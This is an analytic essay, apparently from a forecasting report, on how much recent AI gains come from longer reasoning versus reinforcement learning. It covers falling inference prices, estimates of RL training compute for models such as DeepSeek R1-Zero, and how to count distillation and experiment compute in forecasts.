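The result depends on which model's inference compute is the baseline, and a forecaster who borrows the rule without checking this can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. This calculation adds the 2 to 3 OOM to what the larger model uses. Pistillo and Villalobos add the same numbers to what the smaller model would normally use, so each answer takes a tenth of the compute. In their example, they also describe an increase in inference compute from 1e11 to 1e15 FLOP as 3 OOM, when it is 4.

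### Where the exchange stops

Small models stop benefiting from extra tokens sooner than large ones. *Kinetics* (2025) tested models of different sizes on olympiad qualifying problems and found that only those with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters benefited from chains of thought longer than 10,000 tokens. It also argues that earlier work made small models look more efficient than they are by underestimating the resources needed to run them. *Rethinking Model Efficiency* (2026) similarly found that, among models that answer questions about images, small ones with long reasoning did worse than larger ones with short answers.

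In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the number of tokens that models could use before their scores levelled off generally grew over time, although returns diminished in every period. The analysis doesn't cover repeated sampling, which might raise that number further where a checker is available.

Inference compute also has no single stopping point. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) argues against treating longer chains, repeated attempts and search over partial answers as interchangeable uses of one budget, because they fail in different ways. A model that starts from a false assumption may keep building on it in a longer chain, while a fresh attempt might avoid it. If the model lacks a necessary fact, neither a longer chain nor a fresh attempt is likely to help.

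Forecasts of transformative AI depend heavily on how many of the relevant tasks have answers that are easy to check reliably. Villalobos and Atkinson expected few economically important tasks to qualify, but suggested hacking and chip design as possible exceptions. Parts of AI research might qualify too, since a researcher can measure whether a change makes a program faster, but finding out whether a change improves a large model may take an expensive training run. Without an easy and reliable check, the evidence supports lowering a training requirement by 1 OOM for most work and perhaps 2 for tasks that divide into steps. A forecaster who lowers it by 3 or more is assuming that right answers are easy to recognise and that the smaller model will sometimes produce one.

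## How far recent gains depend on paying for longer reasoning

The exchange rates show how much a developer could gain from extra inference compute, but not how much of the progress since 2024 came from it. In October 2025, Toby Ord tried to estimate this and concluded that most of what developers gained by training models to reason came from letting them write far more text per answer. Such gains cost money every time the model is used, and they may run out once the reasoning costs as much as hiring a person.

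### Ord's comparison of two Claude models

The calculation requires scores for a reasoning model and the base model it was built from. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the reasoning model. He assumed that its base was the October 2024 release of Sonnet 3.5, which users nicknamed Sonnet 3.6. Epoch AI had published both models' benchmark scores and the number of tokens they generated.

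Ord plotted the scores against the number of tokens, with tokens on a logarithmic scale. Sonnet 3.7's results at different reasoning lengths lay close to a straight line, so each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points. The older model scored slightly below the line. Ord attributed the gap between its score and the line, at the same number of tokens, to reinforcement learning (RL) alone. He attributed the rest of the gain, up to the score with the longest reasoning, to inference.

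| Benchmark | Gain at the same length, points | Gain from longer chains, points | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (olympiad qualifying maths) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longest reasoning chains on MATH were about 30 times the length of the older model's answers, and those on GPQA Diamond were more than 10 times as long. The AIME split is probably too extreme, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100% and a straight line fits poorly near either end. When Ord fitted an S-shaped curve instead, longer chains still accounted for the larger share of the gain.

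Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier compared the same two models and attributed the gain about equally to RL and longer reasoning. They measured the RL gain by comparing the older model with Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning switched off. But even then, Sonnet 3.7's answers were about twice as long. On Ord's line for MATH, doubling the length adds about 5.7 points, nearly as much as the 6 points he attributes to RL at a fixed length. Ho and Berg therefore seem to have attributed some of the gain from longer answers to RL, a problem they had noted themselves.

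Ord's percentages show how much of the gain a user can get without paying for more tokens, not what caused the improvement. RL taught the model to use long chains, and the older model would probably have gained little from writing 30 times as much. If the calculation lengthened the chains first and added RL afterwards, it would attribute most of the gain to RL.

It matters how far recent gains depend on longer reasoning, because inference costs grow with the number of users and training costs do not. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training a model and $1 billion on running it for customers. If extra RL adds 10% to the training bill, the total rises from $2 billion to $2.1 billion. If every answer becomes 30 times as long, the total rises to $31 billion.

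### Whether one pair of models is enough

A commenter on Ord's work accepted that inference scaling was important at the time, but objected to drawing general conclusions from public comparisons. Two released models can differ in their base model, post-training and test settings, and their scores don't separate the effects of these differences. The commenter wanted comparisons at fixed budgets across several generations of models.

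One of these differences probably strengthens Ord's argument. If Sonnet 3.7 started from a better base model than he assumed, some of the gain at a fixed reasoning length came from that base, and RL contributed even less. A more serious problem is that his evidence is hard to generalise from, because it covers one pair of models from one company, both from the start of the reasoning period. Ord says the next step is to compare successive generations of reasoning models, but that outsiders would struggle to do this because released models also include improvements unrelated to RL.

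The commenter also argued that the output of today's inference can be used to train later models, as in the cycle Ord had described for AlphaGo Zero. Developers already do something similar when they train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones. This would turn a cost per use into a one-time cost. How completely it does so is an empirical question that Ord's snapshot of two models can't settle.

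### Longer tasks and more expensive tasks

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection, that models now use more compute per task partly because people give them bigger tasks. A person would also charge more for a bigger task, so the post proposes measuring the cost of an AI run as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same work.

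Suppose a model does a one-hour job for $5 when a person would charge $100, and its successor does a ten-hour job for $50 when a person would charge $1,000. The cost per task has risen tenfold but is still 5% of the human price, so cost does not prevent another step of the same kind. If the ten-hour job instead cost $500, the successor would be at half the human price, and another such step would make it more expensive than a person.

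The post argues that each model has a range of task lengths over which its costs rise in proportion to length, as a person's do, and that better models extend this range. Beyond it, extra compute helps less and less. Where answers are easy to check, the post's guess is that eight times the compute might double the length of task a model can complete. A person's costs would only double, so each doubling would make the model four times as expensive relative to a person.

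Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this better kind, with gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad a likely exception. The charts in the post use invented data to illustrate the idea, so they are not evidence for it. A reader suggested testing it by checking whether the cost of AI runs is doubling faster than the time horizon. If both double every four months, cost is rising in proportion to the length of the tasks.

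We can't answer this from costs on ordinary benchmarks, because the questions stay the same length. For the same reason, when the best model's cost on a fixed set of questions goes up, bigger tasks can't be the explanation.

### What happened to the price of a given ability

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's account, including that RL helps largely by making long outputs useful and that the first users of a new ability may pay a lot for it. But it argues that the burden doesn't last, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold each year.

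Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold over the eight months, or about fivefold a year. Anthropic also made Claude's reasoning considerably shorter between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

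*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best value when they appeared, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on AIME. The 90% intervals are wide, at 2.4 to 11.5 and 5.3 to 25.9. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems, the estimate was 4.7, but with only 13 data points the interval includes a rise in cost.

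Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen even while inference gets cheaper. If the price of inference falls to a tenth but the next small improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs 10 times as much as the last. The questions hadn't changed, so this was inference scaling in Redwood Research's sense, at least on these benchmarks.

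Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have risen at constant cost. Among the best-value models, progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast once they controlled for the cost of the run. It was about 15% slower on AIME and about 19% slower on SWE-bench Verified.

This reverses Ord's ranking, in which AIME depended most on longer chains. He compared the token counts of two models a few months apart, whereas Gundlach and colleagues tracked the dollar costs of dozens of models over a year and a half. An ability that at first takes many tokens can soon become cheap. On AIME, a model with a $0.10 budget did about as well as one with a $1 budget had done three months earlier. That supports Epoch AI's reply for competition maths, but the GPQA result shows that the reply applies less well to science questions.

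### Why the price estimates disagree

Other estimates of the fall in price range from almost nothing to several hundredfold a year. Epoch AI earlier found that the price per token of reaching particular scores fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. It now says this work isn't ideal evidence, because it leaves out the extra tokens that reasoning models use and can be skewed by models trained to do well on benchmarks. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) found that between May 2024 and February 2025, the cost of getting a correct answer halved every 2.6 months on one set of maths problems, a roughly 25-fold fall per year, but only every 7.1 months on the harder AIME, a roughly threefold fall per year.

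The slowest estimated price declines come from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which applies the methods of official price statistics to posted prices for more than 3,000 models. From January 2025 to July 2026, the list price of the same model fell by about 7% a year. After adjusting for the rising capability of the models on sale, Zhu estimates that the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

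| Estimate | What it follows | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given benchmark score, best-value models | Falls 5 to 10 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running the record-holding model | Rises 3 to 18 times |
| Epoch AI | Cost of a given capability | Falls very roughly 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | List price per token at a given capability, whole market | Falls 1.7 times |
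| Zhu | List price per token of the same model | Falls 1.1 times |

Part of the disagreement is about whether the buyer is paying for tokens or for completed tasks. A price per token doesn't reflect the savings when a model finishes in an eighth of the tokens, as GPT-5.2 did on FrontierMath, or the added cost when a model uses more tokens than it needs. The period also matters, because Zhu's adjusted index fell only in 2025 and shows no clear movement from January to July 2026, after the data of Gundlach and colleagues end.

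Zhu also averages over every model on sale, including many that a careful buyer would avoid, but this explains less than one might expect. When Zhu follows only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price per token still falls by a factor of only 1.6 or 2.3 a year, depending on the level.

Ord's argument depends more on the cost of completing a task than on the price of a token, and the evidence on task cost is weaker. The August 2026 version of *The Price of Intelligence* said that the buyer's price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. The November revision withdraws this claim and says only that the data don't establish a fall. Zhu had token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and applied them to every earlier month.

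Zhu also reports that Emberson and Roodman estimated a much faster fall in the cost of completing tasks. They compared costs across models, reasoning settings and token budgets, and found that the cost fell by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. Roodman repeated that rate in a September 2026 article for Epoch AI. Zhu's figures are too limited to refute it, since they cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Emberson and Roodman's data.

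Customers are paying less per token but using more tokens. Fortune (2026) reported that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, but spending on language models had doubled between late 2025 and June. In September, Fortune reported data from the payments company Ramp showing that American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens, down from $1.15 in March. Some of that drop came from customers choosing weaker models, as frontier models' share of usage fell from 53% to 45% between early August and September.

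### AI costs and human wages

An AI run can become much more expensive and still cost far less than paying a person. The following costs can be converted into working time at an assumed wage of $50 an hour.

| Work | Cost of the AI run | Equivalent time at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| All of GPQA Diamond, median best-value model | $0.08 | 6 seconds |
| One SWE-bench Verified problem, if a full run costs $5,000 | $10 | 12 minutes |
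| One data-analysis task, GPT-6 Astra | $8.46 | 10 minutes |
| One data-analysis task, GLM | $0.055 | 4 seconds |
| One ARC-AGI puzzle, OpenAI's o3 at high effort | about $3,000 | 60 hours |

The GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI figures come from Gundlach and colleagues, who also report that some models cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified. The $5,000 is an illustrative total, spread over the benchmark's 500 problems. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) gives the costs of the data-analysis tasks at list prices from October 2026.

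The science questions would take experts many hours, so that run would still be cheaper than the experts even if it cost a thousand times as much. By contrast, people usually solve ARC-AGI's visual puzzles in minutes, and in December 2024 o3 cost hundreds of times more than a person would have. For a software problem or a data-analysis task, the saving depends on how long the work would take someone who knows the material, and a run that costs ten minutes' pay isn't always cheaper than that person.

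Failures and checking also add to the cost. If GPT-6 Astra succeeded on half of its attempts and a person spent five minutes checking each one, a correct result would cost about $25, or half an hour's pay. Dividing the work among several agents raises the cost further. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, it multiplied the cost per task by between 1.7 and 4, depending on the type of model.

These examples suggest that how closely the cost of longer reasoning approaches human wages depends on the task. On some puzzles, models already cost more than a person in 2024, while on exam questions they still cost far less. For agents doing office work, the most expensive models seem close enough to human wages that one or two more tenfold increases in cost would matter a great deal.

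### How much of the gain can recur

Developers can lengthen a model's reasoning until it costs as much as paying a person, and can then lengthen it further only as prices fall. If the cost of a given result falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a chain of reasoning 30 times as long will cost what the short one used to after one and a half to two years. At that rate, the extra reasoning in Ord's comparison was expensive at first but should no longer be.

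The cost of reaching a new ability at the frontier may not fall as fast each year as the price of an existing one. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 1.4 a year in the price decline to cheaper hardware and about 3 to better algorithms. On AIME, the remaining factor of about 2.5 seems to come from competition, which can't keep lowering prices once they are close to costs. Their category of better algorithms also includes distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Distillation makes an existing ability cheaper but doesn't lower the cost of reaching a new one, because somebody has to build and run the large model first.

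Small models may also look cheap for their ability partly because benchmarks overstate that ability, as Epoch AI concedes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5, the company's flagship from eleven weeks earlier. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that Luna did better than GPT-5.5 on 7 of 10 tests of agentic and professional work, but scored 41% to GPT-5.5's 82% on recalling details from long documents. Buyers who need that recall still have to pay for the flagship. If demand for compute exceeds supply, as Epoch AI thinks likely, access to the best models could become more expensive even while older abilities keep getting cheaper.

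Longer reasoning can therefore keep producing gains while its cost stays a constant share of human wages, but only as fast as other progress makes inference cheaper at the frontier. On these figures, cheaper hardware and better algorithms together cut the price of inference by a factor of about 4 a year, and the reduction for new abilities is probably smaller. Cotra's method already has terms for the price of compute and the efficiency of algorithms. A forecaster who adds the whole 5 to 10 times a year on top of those terms would count much of the same progress twice.

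## How to count the compute spent on reinforcement learning

The price of an answer covers only running the finished model. Developers first had to train models to reason at length, and the compute for that reinforcement learning (RL) belongs in Cotra's training total. RL compute is hard to estimate. For the best-documented reasoning model, estimates range from 0.2% to 20% of pretraining compute.

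### One step of training

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gives the settings of one run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took the pretrained version of V3, its general-purpose model, and trained it by RL alone to make R1-Zero, the forerunner of the R1 model it released in January 2025. Each step went roughly like this:

1. The training program drew 32 questions in subjects such as maths, programming and logic, where a computer could check the answers.
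2. The model wrote 16 separate answers to each question, reasoning at length first. That made 512 rollouts.
3. Fixed rules scored each rollout. In maths the program compared the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it ran the code against tests.
4. The program compared each score with the average for the same question. If 4 of the 16 answers were right, the right ones came out at +1.7 standard deviations and the wrong ones at −0.6.
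5. It adjusted the parameters to make the tokens in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely.

DeepSeek did this 10,400 times. When all 16 answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them, even though generating them took as much compute as usual.

### From tokens to FLOP

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter the model uses, and training on it takes about 6, as in pretraining. This gives

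RL FLOP = P × (2 × tokens generated + 6 × tokens trained on)

where P is the number of parameters used per token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. If the developer trains once on everything the model writes, the total is 8 FLOP per parameter per token. A second pass over the same rollouts adds another 6. Throwing away half the rollouts before training brings the average down to 5.

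For long reasoning, 8 is an underestimate. DeepSeek penalised the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself, and running that copy over the rollouts adds about 2. The model also uses compute to attend to what it has already written. Epoch AI estimates that this doubles the compute V3 needs for generation at around 4,000 tokens. Together, these might raise the total by half.

Epoch AI also estimated an average rollout length of about 4,000 tokens from DeepSeek's charts. At that length, R1-Zero generated 10,400 × 512 × 4,000 tokens, or about 21 billion. Multiplying by 37 billion parameters and 8 FLOP per parameter per token gives 6.3e21 FLOP. Pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3e24 FLOP, so the RL added about 0.2%.

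Ege Erdil of Epoch AI had used nearly the same formula in early 2025 and got a result a hundred times higher. DeepSeek had not yet published how many rollouts it used per step, so he used numbers from its earlier work and warned that they were his biggest source of uncertainty.

| | Erdil's estimate | Published settings |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
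| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Tokens generated, at 4,000 per answer | 2.1 trillion | 21 billion |
| RL compute | 6.1e23 FLOP | 6.3e21 FLOP |
| Share of pretraining compute | about 20% | about 0.2% |

The published chip time also rules out the higher figure. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. To do 6.1e23 FLOP in that time, the chips would have had to run faster than their maximum speed.

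The average length is still a guess. After step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and the answers became much longer. If the true average was 8,000 tokens, the RL share rises to 0.4%.

Over this run, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, partly because the model learned to write longer responses. Adding the RL compute to the pretraining compute gives a correct count of FLOP, but it raises the total by less than half a percent, and no pretraining trend would predict such a large gain in accuracy from that increase. The total is therefore a poor guide to how much RL improved the model.

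### Why GPU-hours give a different answer

The same run looks 10 to 20 times larger when measured in GPU-hours. The RL took 3.75% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues' figures. Each GPU must therefore have done far less arithmetic per hour during RL.

Generation is a large part of the reason. In pretraining, a chip reads a block of parameters from memory and applies it to thousands of tokens at once. In generation, the model writes each rollout one token at a time, so the chip has to read the same parameters again for every new token and is often idle while it waits for data from memory. Generating many rollouts together helps, but the chip must store information about the text so far in each one, which limits how many it can handle.

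Rollouts also vary in length, so chips may sit idle until the longest one finishes. Khatri and colleagues reduced this waste by splitting their chips into generators and trainers that ran at the same time. The generators received new parameters even in the middle of an answer. Scoring can cause delays too. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering because the tests took so long to run.

An outsider who knows only the GPU-hours has to guess what share of the chips' peak speed the developer achieved. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining. For RL, their main text gives 5% to 20% and their appendix gives 1% to 10%. R1-Zero's run comes out at about 2% to 4% of the 16-bit peak, which fits the appendix's range better.

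The guess about chip utilisation can shift an estimate of RL compute by an order of magnitude. Nvidia reported that RL for its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model took 140,000 H100 GPU-hours. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation, which gives about 1.5e23 FLOP. At 2% utilisation, the estimate would be 1e22 FLOP.

Chip time is still the better measure of cost. At Epoch AI's price of $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek got about 6e17 FLOP per dollar of pretraining, but only 3e16 to 6e16 per dollar of RL. Cotra's affordability calculation uses one price per FLOP for the whole run. If most of a future run were RL at this efficiency, it would cost 10 to 20 times as much as her method implies.

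Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1 cost $294,000 to train, on top of about $6 million for the base model. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is 147,000 GPU-hours, about two thirds of them for R1-Zero. Erdil had guessed $1 million. He overestimated the FLOP by a much larger factor, but he also assumed that RL used chips about as efficiently as pretraining did, which lowered his cost estimate and partly offset the error.

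### What other developers have disclosed

DeepSeek is unusual in publishing its settings. For most other models, outsiders have to work from a chart or a remark in an announcement.

| Model | What the developer disclosed | Estimated RL compute | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero | Settings and GPU-hours | 6e21 to 1.3e22 FLOP | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | Settings | 4e19 FLOP | Under 0.01% |
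| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | GPU-hours | 1e22 to 1.5e23 FLOP | Under 1% |
| OpenAI's o3 | Ten times o1 | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI's Grok 4 | "Pretraining scale" | 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP | 10% to 100% |

OpenAI's figure comes from a chart it showed when it announced o3, four months after o1. The chart showed o3 with ten times o1's training compute but didn't specify the kind of training. Epoch AI concluded that the chart almost certainly showed RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on AIME, which would be very unlikely if the chart showed total training compute.

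For Grok 4, xAI said it had run RL on its 200,000-GPU cluster "at pretraining scale", and that new infrastructure and algorithms had made training six times as compute-efficient. Ord puts Grok 4's post-training at about 1e26 FLOP, which assumes that RL used as many FLOP as pretraining. If xAI meant equal GPU-hours, and its chips did a tenth to a fifth as much arithmetic per hour during RL, the figure would be 1e25 to 2e25. Ord adds that all this compute doesn't seem to have improved Grok 4's performance much, perhaps because RL is so inefficient for frontier models.

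MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, revealed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in early 2026. Denain and Wu used this to estimate how much went into final training runs, but their estimates don't separate RL from pretraining.

### Whether RL caught up with pretraining

While reinforcement learning (RL) uses much less compute than pretraining, a developer can scale it up with little effect on total training compute. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

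Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, as it had between o1 and o3, it would reach the level of the largest training runs by about 2026. After that it could grow only as fast as training compute in general, around fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow as well. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had similarly written in January 2025 that every company was spending little on the RL stage, that raising this spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were racing to increase it to hundreds of millions and then billions.

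Epoch AI saw other ways the forecast could fail. Developers might run out of suitable problems before they ran out of chips, or RL might not carry over well from maths and programming to less clear-cut work. Progress might also continue after compute growth slowed, if most past progress had come from better data and algorithms.

The forecast started from Erdil's figure of 6e23 FLOP, which is about 2.2 orders of magnitude below a training run of 1e26 FLOP. The corrected figure of 6e21 FLOP is 4.2 orders of magnitude below it. At the same pace, reinforcement learning compute would take 13 to 21 months to catch up from R1's level instead of 7 to 11, and somewhat longer in both cases because the largest training runs were growing too.

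Even so, xAI claimed in July 2025, only six months after R1, that its RL compute had caught up with its pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues describe the increase in RL compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 as similar to the tenfold increase from o1 to o3. If so, and if the two Grok models had similar pretraining, Grok 3's RL already used about a tenth as much compute as its pretraining, so xAI started far ahead of DeepSeek. R1 was probably a bad guide to how much RL compute the largest companies were using.

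If xAI's claim is accurate, the first half of Epoch AI's forecast therefore held for at least one company. It is harder to tell whether growth then slowed, because the estimates above don't cover RL compute for a series of later models from any one company. Total compute, which was supposed to limit RL, didn't rise steadily, since GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5.

### What more RL compute buys

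Khatri and colleagues ran the first large study of how performance rises with RL compute, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 maths problems with checkable answers. They held back 1,000 of the problems, and every 100 steps they had the model try each of these 16 times. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

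R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the share of attempts that succeed after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. In one set of comparisons, the paper's best recipe had a B of about 2. With that value, a model has made 80% of its total gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times.

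Different recipes had different ceilings. In one comparison, computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other popular adjustments mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better with little compute fell behind with more, so a developer who tests only at small scale can pick the wrong recipe.

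The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe they call ScaleRL, which also had a ceiling of 0.61. From three separate runs, they estimated a margin of error of 0.02. In the largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and used it to predict the rest. The model's results stayed close to the prediction up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

A ceiling of this kind applies to one model, one recipe and one set of problems. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its improvement at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. This is a problem for any rule that adds RL FLOP to pretraining FLOP as though they were interchangeable, because how much a developer gains from RL depends on how good the pretrained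 model is. Near the ceiling, extra RL on the same model and problems achieves almost nothing.

Other researchers fit a simpler curve with no ceiling, in which every tenfold increase in compute brings the same improvement. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that most developers can't afford enough RL to reach the flat part of the S-curve, so a straight line on a logarithmic scale describes their runs just as well. Both curves fitted its data almost perfectly. In maths, they also reliably predicted results at up to twice the compute, but their predictions were less reliable in coding and planning, where training was noisier.

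Khatri and colleagues' own predictions went only a little further, to 2.8 times the compute for Scout. The two curves differ greatly at a hundred times the compute, where one has flattened and the other is still rising, but no published test comes near that scale. Forecasters can use the curves to plan the next run, but not to extend a trend over several orders of magnitude.

### Compute outside the final run

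Developers also use compute before and alongside a run, and proposals differ on how much of it to count toward the finished model. R1 is a useful test case because DeepSeek used earlier models to produce some of its training data, rather than simply continuing to train R1-Zero. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek included some of R1-Zero's cleaned-up answers in a small starter dataset, then did another round of RL. The resulting model wrote about 600,000 correct solutions. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on these and 200,000 other examples, then ran a final stage of RL.

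On this account, R1's parameters were never trained in the R1-Zero run, which supplied only text. Two passes over the 4.3 billion tokens of fine-tuning data took about 1.9e21 FLOP. The last RL stage had 1,700 steps and took about 1e21 FLOP, if its rollouts were as numerous and as long as those assumed for R1-Zero. A forecaster who counts only the compute used to train R1's own parameters would therefore put post-training at about 3e21 FLOP and leave out the 6e21 or more that went into R1-Zero, although R1 was built partly on R1-Zero's output.

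**Synthetic data.** Generating the solutions that DeepSeek kept took about 3e20 FLOP, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The total was higher because DeepSeek had the model answer each question several times and discarded the wrong answers. Denain and Wu would exclude this compute from the final run, since they count only the pretraining and post-training of the model itself and treat data generation as research. Ord, however, says that inference used in training counts towards the 1e25 FLOP threshold above which the EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for models. His examples include o1 writing training data for o3.

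Ord's rule suits Cotra's question better, because a project that needs the data must be able to pay for it. It is also more consistent. Both rules count the compute a model uses to generate its own rollouts in RL, and it would be odd to exclude the compute for the same text because a different model wrote it. But a developer may train many models on one dataset, so a total for the whole industry should count the compute used to generate that dataset only once.

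When a developer trains a model on a stronger model's output (distillation), the compute used for the new model's own RL can be misleadingly small. Phi-4-reasoning needed very little RL, but it had already been trained on reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini, and Llama-Nemotron had been trained on reasoning from R1. Epoch AI suspects that even the non-reasoning version of Grok 3 was trained on the output of reasoning models, because it does so well on AIME. Denain and Wu report Anthropic's claim that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude.

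A forecast of when an ability will first exist has to include the training compute of the stronger teacher model, because nobody could have trained the student before the teacher. For a forecast of how soon other companies can copy the ability, the relevant figure is the student's own compute, plus whatever the developer pays for the teacher's answers.

**Failed runs and experiments.** Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's in a slightly later period and 22.6% of MiniMax's. Including failed runs and experiments would make a model's cost about 4 to 10 times that of its final training run. The multiple is probably smaller in FLOP, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. MiniMax's share is uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training spending went on one video model, whose cost Denain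 and Wu put between $5 million and $51 million.

Davidson's model counts all of this research compute, while Cotra's formula counts only the final run. Either approach can work if the forecaster is consistent. A forecaster who bases the requirement on final runs should compare it with what companies will spend on final runs, which is perhaps a tenth to a quarter of their research budgets. The proportion was similar in Khatri and colleagues' study, where one run used 100,000 of the more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Another developer can now use ScaleRL without repeating the experiments, so the compute used in failed runs is more relevant to estimating what the first developer needs than what later developers need.

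The hardest case is when each model writes the training data for its successor. AlphaGo Zero went through about 1,160 such rounds, by Ord's calculation. People treat them as a single training run because DeepMind kept updating the same network. If DeepMind had instead trained a new, separately named network in each round, counting only the final run would have left out all but a tiny fraction of the compute.

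MIRI's proposed international agreement would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP and post-training runs above 1e23 FLOP. Erdil's estimate would have put R1-Zero's RL at six times the post-training limit, while a calculation from the published settings puts it well below. A limit on each run also does little to restrict a loop of many smaller runs unless regulators add up their compute.

Ruiloba Portilla's analysis for MIRI concludes that the conditions for such a loop exist. Developers favour small models that are cheap to run, and the cost of putting a model of a given ability through one set of benchmarks has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, though the estimates vary enormously. The data can't show whether any company is running the loop. The consistent rule for forecasting when an ability first becomes affordable would be to add up the generation and training compute of every round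 since the original base model, but only the developer has the records to do that.

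## Whether training on long tasks costs as much as the framework predicted

In Cotra's formula, training compute rises in proportion to effective horizon length. If a developer can judge a skill only after an hour of work, each training sample takes 3,600 times as much compute as a one-second sample, and the model still needs the same number of samples. That is why her long-horizon anchor is about 6 orders of magnitude above her short one.

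Cotra told Filan in 2021 that nobody had studied effective horizon length directly. She expected it to grow, because the settings researchers used for Atari games in 2015 trained a model to optimize over roughly the next 7 seconds, while those for StarCraft and Dota in 2020 covered 5 to 10 minutes. As a test, she proposed training a model on a puzzle game that good players need an hour to solve and that gives no score until the end, to see whether this takes as much compute as a horizon of 30 to 60 minutes implies. If it took much less, she would put a lot more weight on short horizons. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) already listed the potential of short-horizon training among her reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner. Reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks that take people hours is the nearest thing to her test so far.

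### One score for thousands of tokens

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) gives a good theoretical reason to expect this kind of training to be expensive, based on how much information a model receives for each token it processes.

In pretraining, the model receives the correct token after each prediction. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so that is the most a model could learn from each token. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the limit falls to about 11 bits, and a model that has already learned a lot can predict much of the rest from context. Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain to be learned for most of pretraining.

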